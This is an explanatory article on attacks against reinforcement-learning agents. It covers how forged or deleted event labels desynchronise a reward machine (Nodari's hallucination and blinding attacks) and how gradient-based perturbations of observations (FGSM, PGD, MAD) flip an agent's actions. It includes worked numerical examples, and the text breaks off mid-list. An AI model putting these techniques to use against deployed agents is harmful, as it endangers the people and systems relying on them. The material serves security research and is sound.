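# Attacks on what a reinforcement-learning agent perceives: hiding information, injecting false information and tampering with event labels

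## How an agent perceives its task, and what a reward machine adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent takes in information about its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it did. Over many attempts it shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring more reward. These agents have learned to play board games and video games and to control robots.

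A trained agent perceives the world only through the information it receives, so an attacker who alters that information can make the agent fail without changing the world or the agent's learned behaviour. The attacker can tamper with the raw data from a camera or another sensor. Some agents also have a *reward machine*, a small automaton that tracks progress through a task and determines the reward. Its input is a stream of detected events, such as a signal that the agent has pressed a button, and an attacker can tamper with that stream too.

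### Observations, actions and rewards

At each discrete time step t, the agent receives an *observation* oₜ, the raw data available to it, such as image pixels or sensor readings. It takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a reward rₜ and a new observation oₜ₊₁. The cycle repeats until the attempt, or *episode*, ends. The agent picks its actions using a rule called its *policy*, written π, and training means improving this rule.

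A reinforcement-learning agent learns from rewards, so nobody has to show it the right action. Nodari (2023), in the master's thesis *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a helicopter flying in a straight line. Even expert pilots would struggle to specify the correct power for each rotor in every situation, but a reward function only has to score how steady the flight is. The designer must still get the reward right. If the agent is rewarded only at the end of a long corridor, it has almost nothing to learn from for most of its training. Careless bonuses along the way can teach it to step back and forth over a milestone and collect the bonus forever.

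The environment is usually modelled as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ, where 0 < γ ≤ 1. An optimal policy maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The model is called "Markov" because it assumes that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. An agent that observes the full state can therefore act optimally using only its latest observation.

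In many real tasks, the observation reveals only some of the state because sensors are noisy or missing, or part of the scene is out of view. This is called *partial observability*. Nodari's example is blackjack, where the visible cards are the observation and the order of the deck is the hidden state. The best play for a given hand can depend on which cards have already left the deck, so a policy based only on the current hand ignores useful information. In general, an optimal policy under partial observability may need the entire history of observations and actions.

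In principle the agent could compress this history into a *belief state*, a probability for every state the world might be in, but this requires the transition and observation probabilities, which a learning agent normally doesn't have. Designers instead give the agent some form of memory. They may join the last few observations together, which covers only short spans, or use a recurrent neural network, which carries information over longer spans but takes a lot of computation to train. Another option is a reward machine, which a very small example can illustrate.

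### The Simple Cookie World

Nodari's Simple Cookie World has two rooms and a hallway between them, where the agent starts. Pressing a button in room 2, to the right, makes a cookie appear in room 1, to the left. Eating the cookie gives a reward of +1 and ends the task. Every step before that gives a reward of -0.1, except the step on which the agent presses the button. The best plan is to go right, press the button, go left and eat the cookie.

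In the original version, the agent can see the contents of both rooms from either one. It needs no memory, because its observation includes whether the cookie is present. In Nodari's variant, the agent sees only the room it is in. It starts the episode on a square in the hallway, where it should go right. Later, on the way back from the button, it crosses the same square and should go left. The observation is identical both times, so a policy that maps each observation to one fixed action must send the agent the same way. If it always turns right, it never reaches the cookie. If it always turns left, it arrives in an empty room without having pressed the button. An agent that chose at random would reach the cookie eventually, with a penalty of 0.1 for each wasted step.

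What the agent lacks is a single fact, namely whether the button press has already happened.

### Labels and machine states

A reward machine stores facts of this sort. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, start from a set P of *events*, task-relevant facts that a detector either finds or does not find at a given time step. The Simple Cookie World has two events, B for "the agent has pressed the button" and C for "the agent has eaten the cookie". A *labelling function* L takes the previous observation, the action and the new observation, and outputs the set of events that it detects at that step:

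σ = L(o, a, o′)

Each such output is a *label*. A label can contain several events or none, in which case it is the empty set {}. L takes the action as an input because some events, such as a button press, concern what the agent did as well as what it sees. At the start there is no previous observation or action, so L's only input is the first observation.

The reward machine itself is a finite-state machine with five parts:

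- U, a finite set of states, here *machine states*, to keep them apart from the states of the environment;
- u₀, the initial machine state;
- T, a set of terminal machine states, which end the task;
- δᵤ, the state-transition function, which takes the current machine state and a label and returns the next machine state;
- δᵣ, the reward function, which takes the current machine state and a label and returns a number.

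This is a *simple* reward machine. In the general form, each machine state returns a reward function instead of a number, but Nodari and the cookie example need only the simple form.

At each step of the combined system, the agent takes action aₜ based on its observation oₜ and the machine state uₜ, then receives oₜ₊₁. The labelling function computes σₜ = L(oₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁). The machine then moves to uₜ₊₁ = δᵤ(uₜ, σₜ) and returns the reward rₜ = δᵣ(uₜ, σₜ). The agent chooses its next action based on the pair (oₜ₊₁, uₜ₊₁), so its policy has the form π(a | o, u).

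The machine for the Simple Cookie World needs three states. In u₀ the agent has not yet pressed the button. In u₁ the cookie is waiting in room 1. The terminal state u₂ means that the agent has eaten it. To see the machine at work, suppose that the button lies three moves to the right of the start and the cookie six moves to the left of the button. An agent that makes no mistakes then produces this run:

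| Step | What the agent does | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | moves right to the button | {} | stays in u₀ | −0.1 each |
| 4 | presses the button | {B} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 5–9 | moves left towards room 1 | {} | stays in u₁ | −0.1 each |
| 10 | reaches the cookie and eats it | {C} | u₁ → u₂ | +1 |

With γ = 1, the rewards add up to 0.2. Eight of the ten labels are empty, and the course of the task depends entirely on the other two.

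The starting square is no longer a problem. The agent crosses it once with the machine in u₀ and once with the machine in u₁, so the policy can assign a different action each time. In u₀, the agent goes right until it finds the button and presses it, and in u₁ it goes left until it reaches the cookie.

A reward machine also makes it easy to specify rewards that depend on history. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the example of an office robot that should fetch coffee and bring it to a desk without stepping on any decorations. The robot earns 1 point for reaching the desk if it has already picked up coffee and nothing otherwise, so its position alone does not determine the reward. Adding the machine state to the position makes the reward Markovian again, and any standard learning algorithm can then be applied to the enlarged problem. A reward machine can express sequences, loops and conditions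 (formally, anything a regular expression can describe), but because it has a finite number of states, it cannot keep an unbounded count of the agent's visits to a place.

### Where the information comes from

Nodari describes the reward machine as a storage medium. The information it stores, such as the fact that the cookie is there, comes from the labelling function. The machine applies a fixed table of transitions to whatever label arrives, without inspecting the world, so its state is only as accurate as the labels that produced it.

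This division of labour can be useful. The label {B} moves the machine to u₁ while the agent is still in room 2, before it can see the cookie. A labelling function could even use information that never appears in the agent's observations, and Nodari suggests that designers could give the agent advice through such a function.

The same arrangement makes the agent depend on L at every step. A person who finds no cookie in room 1 can reconsider, but the agent learned to "go left" in u₁ from episodes in which the cookie was always there. If a label is wrong, through detector error or tampering, the machine state no longer matches the real progress of the task, and the agent chooses actions for the wrong stage of the task.

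### Perfect reward machines

How much must a machine store? Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, the main work on reward machines under partial observability, give an exact standard. A reward machine is *perfect* for an environment, with respect to a labelling function L, if for every history that any policy can produce

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, uₜ, aₜ).

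The left side is the probability of the next observation and reward given everything that has happened so far, and the right side is the same probability given only the current observation, machine state and action. If the two are always equal, the machine state holds everything from the past that is relevant to the future, and the problem is Markovian again.

The three-state machine passes this test in the Simple Cookie World. The current view can leave only one fact unknown, whether a cookie is waiting in room 1, and the states u₀ and u₁ record it. The original cookie domain of Toro Icarte and colleagues is harder. It has three rooms, and the button makes a cookie appear at random in either the green room or the blue one. After the press, an agent may look into the green room, find nothing, and leave. From then on the cookie must be in the blue room, but a machine with a single state for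 "there is a cookie somewhere" cannot record this. The perfect machine has four states: no cookie, cookie in an unknown room, cookie in the green room, and cookie in the blue room. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020), which applies its own learning method to a slightly modified version of this domain, reports that its agent recovered the perfect machine every time.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compare this machine with two others that give the same rewards. One reproduces the reward signal but stores nothing that would help with the task. The other has three states and amounts to a fixed routine of pressing the button, looking in the blue room, and going to the green room if the cookie is not there. That routine is optimal even though its machine stores less than the perfect one, so optimal behaviour does not require a perfect machine.

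Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the problem enlarged by a perfect machine is also optimal for the original, partially observable problem. They also prove that a perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many belief states. The construction is crude, with one machine state for each belief state and one event for each pair of action and observation. Nodari remarks that the theorem does not establish how large the machine will be or which labelling function it needs. Perfection is defined with respect to the labelling function L, so the same machine can be perfect with one labelling function and useless with another.

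In three partially observable grid domains, including the cookie domain, agents that learned a reward machine from experience clearly outperformed A3C, PPO and ACER, three established learning algorithms that used recurrent neural networks as memory. However, Toro Icarte and colleagues gave their method a working set of event detectors in advance.

### Learning one policy for each machine state

The standard training method builds on *Q-learning*. A Q-function Q(o, a) estimates the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a on observation o and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent compares its old estimate with the reward it received plus the best estimate at the next observation, and moves the old estimate part of the way:

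Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

Here the maximum is over all next actions a′, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of each update. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring. For large problems, a neural network replaces the table of Q-values.

*Q-learning with reward machines*, or QRM, gives each machine state u its own value function Qᵤ. In the Simple Cookie World one function learns to find the button and another to find the cookie. The larger gain comes from reusing experience. A reward machine is a known, fixed table, and it has no influence on how the world responds to an action. After a single step (o, a, o′) with label σ, the agent can therefore work out what reward and what next machine state it would have got from *any* machine state, and it updates all the value functions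 at once. For every u in U, with u′ = δᵤ(u, σ):

Qᵤ(o, a) ← Qᵤ(o, a) + α [ δᵣ(u, σ) + γ max Q₍ᵤ′₎(o′, a′) − Qᵤ(o, a) ]

where Q₍ᵤ′₎ is the value function of the machine state u′. If u′ is terminal, the term with γ drops out.

If the office robot wanders to the desk without coffee early in training, ordinary learning teaches it only that the desk is a poor place to look for coffee. QRM also updates the value function for the machine state "has coffee", in which the same steps would have earned the reward, so the robot already has some practice in reaching the desk when it first picks up a cup. With a machine of n states, QRM makes n updates from each step but must store n tables or n neural networks. Toro Icarte and colleagues later proposed a variant with a single value function that takes the machine state as an extra input. With tables it behaves identically to QRM, and with neural networks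 it did slightly better in their experiments.

Tabular QRM converges to an optimal policy in a fully observable environment if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. This guarantee does not hold under partial observability. In the Simple Cookie World, for example, an agent may walk from the hallway into room 1 while the machine is in u₀ and find no cookie. QRM also uses this step to update the value function of u₁, although in u₁ the cookie would have been there. The update lowers the estimated value of entering room 1 in u₁, where entering is the right action. This does no harm when the agent observes the full state, because "hallway, no cookie" and "hallway, cookie in room 1" are then different states with separate entries in the table.

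QRM is often used with *reward shaping*, which adds small intermediate rewards for progress. Shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged if each added reward has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number to every state. With a reward machine, Φ can be computed automatically, because the machine already defines the stages of the task and the value of each stage can be calculated from the machine's transitions and rewards.

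### How people build labelling functions

The discussion so far assumes that L is given, as does much of the research. In a grid world, the labelling function is a few lines of code with access to the simulator, which output {B} if the agent stood at the button and its last action was a press. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) regard the need for a labelling function as a serious obstacle to wider use, because the user has to write one for each environment and task, and standard environments do not include one. The function should also be general enough to support many tasks but specific enough for the current one, so the user has to either keep extending it or anticipate everything from the start. Krug and Neider instead remove L and put conditions on the raw state, such as inequalities between coordinates, directly on the machine's transitions.

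Outside a simulator there is usually no such variable, so events have to be detected from sensor data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, list external sensors, handcrafted heuristics, models fitted to previously collected data, and models trained alongside the policy, all of which make mistakes. More recent work uses large pretrained models. In *RM-VLM* (2026), a language model generates the reward machine and its list of events from a plain description of the task, and a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, checks each observation for those events. The paper contrasts this with ARM-FM, which also relies on pretrained models but implements the labelling function from the environment's source code, and with Ground-Compose-Reinforce, which learns it from recorded runs that people have labelled by hand. *Active Reward Machine Inference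 From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) treats both the machine and the labelling function as unknown and infers them together.

For security, where event detection runs matters as much as how it works. When observations are images, detection may need a large vision model, and Nodari thinks it reasonable to run that model in a separate program from the one that computes the policy and updates the reward machine. This makes both programs easier to develop and maintain. The detector could even run on a separate labelling server, which would receive the agent's latest observations and action over a network and send back the set of detected events. Nodari offers these as plausible designs and does not survey deployed systems. In either design, the label has to pass from one program to another before the reward machine can use it, and an attacker who intercepts the label can change it.

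## What an attacker can remove, add or alter

### Where label attacks fit among other attacks

An attacker could tamper with signals other than the label. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy or the Q-values. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) sorts attacks on such systems by the part of the Markov decision process that the attacker disturbs. An attacker can change the agent's *observations*, for example by planting malicious software in the program that processes camera images or by altering the wireless traffic between a robot and its computer. An attacker can change the *actions* by interfering with a motor or its command signal, so that the robot moves badly even when the agent chooses well. An attacker can also change the *dynamics*, the way the world responds. For example, a learned policy may fail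 if someone later changes the surface of a road or shifts the weight inside a robot.

This scheme does not include rewards. Of the twelve attacks that Xiao and colleagues compare, ten target observations, one targets actions and one targets the dynamics.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a newer scheme, covering research published between 2021 and 2025. It groups attacks by their target, which can be the state space, the reward function, the action space or the model itself, meaning the network's structure and weights. The state space is again the most common target, in 14 of the 24 works in the survey's summary table. This class includes both falsifying the agent's observations and altering the environment. An attacker who erases an obstacle from a robot's camera feed leaves the obstacle there to hit, whereas one who pours oil on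 the floor makes the floor slippery, and the camera may well show the oil. From here on, *observation attack* means only tampering that changes what the agent receives while the world stays as it is.

Neither scheme has a class for label attacks. They most resemble observation attacks, because both change the information the agent acts on without changing the world itself. During training, tampering with labels would also corrupt the reward that the machine computes. Once the agent has stopped learning, it no longer uses the reward, so the tampering affects only the machine state.

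Nodari considers attacks on the reward machine's structure, the rewards it returns and its movement between states. Designers fix the structure before training, and the rewards matter only while the agent learns, so neither is a good target after training. The movement between states depends on the transition function δᵤ and the labelling function L. Nodari targets L, whose output an attacker may be able to intercept on its way to the machine.

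### The attacker's position, timing, knowledge and goal

An attacker can interfere at several points as information travels to the agent. At the sensor, the attacker can change what a camera or microphone records. Later targets are the *observation vector*, which is the list of numbers that the sensor's software passes to the agent, and then the event label. The point of attack matters because two programs may use the same data. Suppose a robot uses the same camera image for steering and event detection. An attacker who alters the image before either program reads it can falsify both the observation and the label. If the attacker alters only the label, the agent acts on a true image combined with a false machine state.

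Speed is a practical limit wherever an attacker interferes. Xiao and colleagues rate three of their ten observation attacks as too slow to run in real time, because computing the change takes longer than the agent takes to act. Deleting an event from a label takes almost no computation, but deciding which event to delete may take a lot.

An attacker can also choose when to tamper. Tampering during training can teach the agent a bad policy, which it keeps using afterwards. Wu and colleagues describe an attack by Sarkar and colleagues that delayed or withheld rewards during training and left agents playing Atari video games at a nearly random level. Tampering after training gives the agent false inputs without changing its policy. Nodari studies only this second case, reasoning that organisations usually train agents on isolated systems behind firewalls and run the finished agents on systems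 closer to the public, but admits that this varies a great deal between organisations. This restriction also excludes agents that keep learning after deployment, for which false labels would distort immediate decisions and also teach a worse policy.

Attackers differ in what they know about the agent. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its network's weights. This is rarely realistic, but it gives an upper bound on the damage. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows nothing about the agent's internals, and *grey-box* attacks lie in between. Xiao and colleagues divide attacks further by whether the attacker knows the network's architecture, knows its weights, or can query it by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. An attacker with none of these advantages, but with access to the original training environment, can train a substitute agent, work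 out an attack on it and then use that attack on the real agent.

The term "black-box" covers attackers with very different access. In one black-box attack by Xiao and colleagues, the attacker reads the Q-values that the victim assigns to each action and trains a copy of the policy on them. Nodari's black-box attacker never queries the agent but reads every label on its way to the reward machine. Nodari concedes that this attack is grey-box if the labelling function counts as part of the agent. In either case, the attacker must be able to change the labels as well as read them, acting as a "man in the middle" between the labelling function and the reward machine.

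An attacker may want the agent to fail, or to do something in particular. In Nodari's example, an agent manages an investment portfolio. A business rival might only want it to lose money, while a fraudster might want it to buy into certain companies. The behaviour the attacker chooses can even improve the agent's performance. Wu and colleagues report that Hussenot and colleagues made an agent playing *Space Invaders* follow a policy of their choice by altering what it saw, and its performance rose almost to the average of a stronger system.

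Nodari expects that an attacker who wants to steer an agent will usually need knowledge of its internals or a way to extract that knowledge. But Yamabe and colleagues, whose work is also covered in the survey by Wu and colleagues, steered agents in robot-arm and driving simulations without access to the agents' policies. Nodari still assumes the simpler goal of making the agent fail in general, which almost any adversary might have. Experiments with this goal also give some idea of how an agent copes with ordinary detector errors.

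### Hallucination attacks and blinding attacks

An attacker can alter a camera image by blanking out part of it, painting in an object that is not there, or shifting every pixel value by a small amount within a fixed limit. The attacker can't make such small shifts to an event label, because each event is either in the label or not, so the only options are to add or remove events.

Nodari defines two classes of attack on this basis. Write 2ᴾ for the set of all possible labels, that is, all subsets of the event set P. A *hallucination attack* is any function

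τ : ℕ × 2ᴾ → 2ᴾ

that takes the time step t and the true label σ and returns the label that reaches the reward machine. Nothing restricts the result, which may contain events that never happened. A *blinding attack* is a function of the same kind that also meets the condition

τ(t, σ) ⊆ σ for every t and every σ.

In a blinding attack, the attacker may delete some or all of the events in the true label but may not add any. Blinding is therefore a special case of hallucination. A function that turns the empty label {} into {B} is a hallucination attack but not a blinding attack, because it adds an event.

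In an *injection-only attack*, the condition is reversed to σ ⊆ τ(t, σ), so the attacker may add false events but cannot remove true ones. Nodari does not treat this case separately and uses "injecting" for replacing the whole label. A separate name is useful because any hallucination can be split into a deletion and an addition. To replace σ with another label σ′, the attacker first removes the events that are not in σ′, then adds the events in σ′ that σ lacks. Changing {B} to {C}, for example, means deleting B and adding C. Only the attack that changes nothing is both blinding and injection-only.

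As defined, τ depends only on the time step and the current label, but some of Nodari's attacks use more information, such as whether an event has already occurred in the episode or which state the machine is in. The definition still works for any single episode because each time step occurs only once, so the attacker's changes can be written as a function of t.

### How many false labels there are

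With n events there are 2ⁿ possible labels, so a hallucinating attacker can replace a true label with any of the 2ⁿ − 1 others. A blinding attacker has fewer options because it can only remove events. It can replace a true label of k events with any of that label's 2ᵏ − 1 proper subsets, including the empty set, and k is usually much smaller than n.

The gap is easy to see in the full Cookie World, Nodari's version of the three-room cookie domain of Toro Icarte and colleagues. The hallway is number 1, the button is in room 3, and the cookie can appear in room 0 or room 2. There are eight events:

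- 0, 1, 2 and 3 give the agent's location, and one of them holds at every step;
- b and c mean that the agent is in the same room as the button or the cookie;
- B and C mean that the agent has pressed the button or eaten the cookie.

Eight events give 256 possible labels. If the agent is in room 2 with the cookie, the true label is {2, c}. A hallucinating attacker can replace it with any of the 255 others, while a blinding attacker can replace it with {2}, {c} or {}. Over ten steps in which every true label contains two events, the hallucinating attacker could send about 1.2 × 10²⁴ different sequences of labels and the blinding attacker about a million, counting the true sequence in both cases.

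The hallucinating attacker has less freedom than these numbers suggest. Only 64 of the 256 labels contain exactly one location, and the other 192 put the agent nowhere or in several places at once. The reward machine for this task has five states, so from any one state the 255 false labels can lead to at most five next states. As Nodari points out, a false label that triggers no transition achieves nothing except to add noise that might give the attacker away.

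In a hallucination attack, the attacker therefore has to know what to send and when, which requires detailed knowledge of the reward machine. Even an attacker with a complete copy of the agent may be unable to find the most damaging path through the machine, because a machine with loops allows infinitely many paths. This is why Nodari set hallucination attacks aside after testing a random version and concentrated on blinding attacks. Blinding attacks give the attacker fewer options, so it is practical to rank targets by simple rules of thumb.

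### Both attacks in the Simple Cookie World

The two-room Simple Cookie World has only the events B and C, so a reader can follow both attacks step by step. The layout is the same as in the earlier example, where an undisturbed agent presses the button at step 4 and eats the cookie at step 10.

For the hallucination attack, suppose the attacker changes only the first label, from {} to {B}, following an example of Nodari's. Because the true label is empty, this is also an injection-only attack.

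| Step | What the agent does | True label | Label received | Machine state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves right | {} | {B} | u₀ → u₁ |
| 2–5 | moves left to the cookie's place | {} | {} | stays in u₁ |
| 6 onwards | keeps trying to go left | {} | {} | stays in u₁ |

Nobody has pressed the button, so there is no cookie. The machine state no longer matches the real progress of the task, which Nodari calls *desynchronisation*. Pressing the button would end the mismatch, because a cookie would then be waiting and u₁ would be correct. But in u₁ the agent goes left, away from the button, so it doesn't take the one action that would correct the state. If the episode ran for 500 steps, the limit in Nodari's experiments, the attacker would have altered 0.2% of the labels.

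The attacker also has to send the false label at the right time. If it had sent {C} instead of {B} at the first step, the machine would have stayed in u₀, because no transition out of u₀ depends on C. After the real button press, the same false label would move the machine to its terminal state u₂, and the task would appear finished even though the cookie had not been eaten.

For the blinding attack, suppose that the attacker deletes B from the label at step 4.

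| Step | What the agent does | True label | Label received | Machine state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | moves right to the button | {} | {} | stays in u₀ |
| 4 | presses the button | {B} | {} | stays in u₀ |
| 5 | presses the button again | {B} | {B} | u₀ → u₁ |
| 6–10 | moves left towards room 1 | {} | {} | stays in u₁ |
| 11 | reaches the cookie and eats it | {C} | {C} | u₁ → u₂ |

After step 4 the cookie is in room 1, but the machine is still in u₀. If the button looks the same as before, the agent has the same observation and machine state as one step earlier, so it presses the button again. This time the machine receives the label. The attack delays the agent by one step and reduces the total reward from the machine from 0.2 to 0.1.

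To make the agent fail, the attacker would have to delete B every time. The agent would then stand at the button and press it until the episode ended. In a 500-step episode, the attacker would alter every label from step 4 onwards, or 99.4% of them.

In this example, a single forged event does more harm than a single deleted one, but this is due to the task, not the definitions. If B is deleted, the agent can press the button again. If the button worked only once, one deletion would keep the machine in u₀ permanently. The attacker could also let B through and delete C at step 10. The agent would then have completed its task by eating the cookie, but the reward machine would not register this and would stay in u₁, with no other cookie to find.

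### When removing an event creates false information

Nodari argues that a blinding attack can only prevent the reward machine from making transitions. This is correct in the Simple Cookie World, because the machine leaves u₀ only when B is present and leaves u₁ only when C is present. The claim holds more generally if every transition requires certain events to be present and ignores all others, and if no two transitions compete for the same label. Deleting events then can't make an unmet condition true, so the machine either makes the transition it would have made anyway or stays where it is. If two transitions did compete, one would need priority, and the other would fire only when some event was missing.

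Reward machines can also have conditions that require an event to be absent. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat every event that a label does not list as false. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention, and each transition carries a logical formula over the events. In its coffee-fetching task, one such formula is "coffee, and no office, and no decoration". If a decoration stood at the coffee machine, the true label {coffee, decoration} would not satisfy the formula. An attacker who deleted the decoration from the label would make the formula true and could set off a transition that should not happen.

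The full Cookie World contains a case of this. This is an inference from Nodari's definition of blinding and description of the machine. Nodari does not draw the conclusion, and no experiment has isolated the effect. The machine has the four states of the perfect machine described earlier (u₀ for no cookie, u₁ for a cookie in an unknown room, u₂ for a cookie in room 0 and u₃ for a cookie in room 2) and a terminal state, u₄, for when the agent has eaten the cookie.

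The transition from u₁ to u₂ can happen in two ways. The agent may enter room 0 and see the cookie, which gives the label {0, c}. Or it may enter room 2 and see no cookie, which gives the label {2} and leaves room 0 as the only place the cookie can be. In the second case, the transition depends on the absence of c.

Suppose that the machine is in u₁ and the agent walks into room 2, where the cookie is. The true label {2, c} should move the machine to u₃. The attacker deletes c, so the machine receives {2} and moves to u₂, the state for a cookie in room 0. The attacker has only removed an event, as the definition of blinding requires, but the machine now records a false location for the cookie, just as it could after a forged event. The deletion is also hard to spot from the label alone, because {2} occurs in normal episodes. The other two labels that a blinding attacker could send here, {c}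 and {}, never do, because they give the agent no location.

The agent's next move is harder to predict. The agent can see the cookie, but the machine state is the one for a cookie in another room, a combination that does not occur when the labels are correct. The policy might send the agent to room 0 or to the cookie in front of it.

In Keys World, another of Nodari's environments, the attacker has more choice. The agent must find two keys, which may be in the same room or in different rooms, to open two doors. A label can list the event k, for a key in the room, twice, so labels here are not strictly sets. If both keys are in room 2 and the agent enters that room at the start of its search, the label is {2, k, k}. The attacker can delete one k, which leaves the label the agent would get if each room held one key, or delete both, which leaves the label it would get in room 2 if both keys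 were in room 0.

In the third environment, Symbol World, the agent reads an instruction about which symbol to collect and where. The events n, s and x stand for the north room, the south room and either room. If a blinding attacker deletes n, the instruction no longer specifies a room. The attacker cannot change n to s, so it can hide the instruction but not replace it with another.

The measurements in the thesis come from running the attacks against these machines, so they do not depend on the claim about transitions. But the claim understates what blinding can do in principle, because whether deleting an event can trigger a transition depends on how the designer has encoded the information. If Cookie World had a ninth event for "this room contains no cookie", the machine could require that event before ruling a room out. Deleting c from {2, c} would then leave {2}, which would trigger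 no transition, and an attacker would have to forge the ninth event to move the machine to u₂. This design would require the labelling function to detect empty rooms as reliably as it detects cookies.

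## Small changes to raw observations

Unlike an event label, a camera image or a list of joint angles can change by an amount too small for a person to notice, and that can be enough to make a neural network choose a different action. This is the best-studied attack on reinforcement-learning agents. At each time step the attacker adds a perturbation δₜ to the true observation,

õₜ = oₜ + δₜ, where |δₜ,ᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i,

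and the agent chooses its action from π(a | õₜ). The number ε is the *perturbation budget*, the largest amount by which the attacker may change any single pixel or sensor reading. Without a budget the attacker could replace the observation with anything at all. With one, the attack also gives a worst case for ordinary sensor error.

### A gradient step on a policy with two actions

Suppose that a robot can either brake or drive on. Its observation consists of four readings, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and its policy computes the score

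z(o) = 3o₁ − 2o₂ + o₃ − 4o₄.

The probability of braking is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the robot takes the more probable action. For o = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2), the score z is 0.2 and the probability of braking is 55%, so the robot brakes.

The attacker wants to lower z. The gradient of z is the list of its slopes, (3, −2, 1, −4), which give the direction and speed at which z changes as each reading rises. Every reading may move by up to ε, so the best choice is to move each one by the full amount in the direction that lowers the score:

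δ = −ε · sign(∇z(o)).

With ε = 0.05, this gives δ = (−0.05, 0.05, −0.05, 0.05). The robot receives (0.45, 0.45, 0.25, 0.25). Its score is −0.3, the probability of braking falls to 43%, and the robot drives on.

The score fell by 0.5, which is ε times the sum of the slopes' sizes (3 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 10). Any budget above 0.02 would have been enough to change the action. Random shifts of up to 0.05 in each reading would change the action in only one case out of nine, because their effects on the score partly cancel. The attacker's shifts all move the score in the same direction, so small changes to the thousands of pixels in an image can add up to a large change in the score.

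A neural network's gradient changes as the observation changes. The *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM, computes the gradient only once and takes a single step that uses the full budget. *Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient for each one, and moves any reading that has exceeded the budget back to the limit. Both methods need the network's gradient, so the attacker must have the network or a substitute for it.

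### Early attacks on Atari agents, and the obvious defence

Huang and colleagues applied FGSM to agents playing Atari video games in 2017. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes how others soon refined the idea. Kos and Song used the agent's value function to guide the search for a perturbation. Lin and colleagues attacked only some of the time steps and lured the agent towards a state of their choice. Behzadan and Munir computed perturbations on one network and used them against another.

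These agents were extremely fragile. Zhang and colleagues attacked their own Atari agents with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 1/255, which lets each pixel change by at most one brightness level. In *Pong* the score fell from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. In *Freeway* it fell from 34 to 0, and in *BankHeist* from about 1,308 to 56.

The obvious defence is *adversarial training*, in which the developer attacks the agent while it learns, so that it learns to act well on altered observations. This works for image classifiers but did badly for the agents Zhang and colleagues tested. When they attacked half the frames during training, the *Pong* agent scored only 10 without an attack and still −21 under one. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the same training cut the score without an attack from 3,168 to 174. Part of the reason may be that an agent that acts badly under attack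 also collects worse experience to learn from, whereas a classifier gets the same training images whatever it answers.

### Maximising the change of action

Robots usually have continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, so there is no single best action for the attacker to displace. Zhang and colleagues proposed the *maximal action difference* attack, or MAD, which looks for the permitted observation õ that changes the agent's action distribution the most. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Many policies draw their action from a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and a fixed covariance matrix Σ. For these, MAD maximises

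(μ(õ) − μ(o))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(õ) − μ(o)),

the squared distance between the two mean actions, with extra weight on the directions in which the policy varies least. At õ = o this distance is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is zero as well and the attacker has to begin from a little random noise.

MAD needs the policy but doesn't estimate which actions are bad, so even a large change in action may be harmless. An attacker can target harmful actions more directly with a *critic*, a learned Q-function for the agent's policy. Pattanaik and colleagues used the critic from the agent's own training to find an observation that leads to a low-value action. That critic may be inaccurate, and some training methods don't learn a Q-function at all. In the *Robust Sarsa* attack of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker trains a new critic by observing the finished agent. An extra term in the training loss stops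 the critic's estimates from jumping when the action changes slightly, because such jumps would send the attack in a useless direction.

### The attack as a decision problem

All these attacks choose each perturbation separately. An attacker may do better by planning, for instance by settling for a step that looks harmless now but puts the agent in a worse position later. To study this, Zhang and colleagues defined the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. It adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a set B(s) for every state s, containing the states that the attacker may show the agent in place of s. They assume that an undisturbed agent would observe the full state. An attacker is a function ν with ν(s) in B(s). The agent picks its action from π(a | ν(s)), while the world continues from the true state s.

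For a fixed policy π, let Ṽ(s) be the expected long-run reward from state s under the worst possible attacker. Zhang and colleagues prove that it satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′) ],

where the minimum is over all ŝ in B(s). The false state ŝ appears only in the policy, and the true state s determines everything else. Starting from any guess for Ṽ and applying the right-hand side over and over leads to the correct values.

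The equation has the same form as the one for an optimal policy, with a minimum in place of a maximum. Zhang and colleagues show that the best attack on a fixed policy is in fact the optimal policy of another Markov decision process, with the following parts:

- its states are the true states of the world;
- its actions are the false states ŝ that the attacker may show;
- the probability of moving from s to s′ is Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a), so the agent has become part of the environment;
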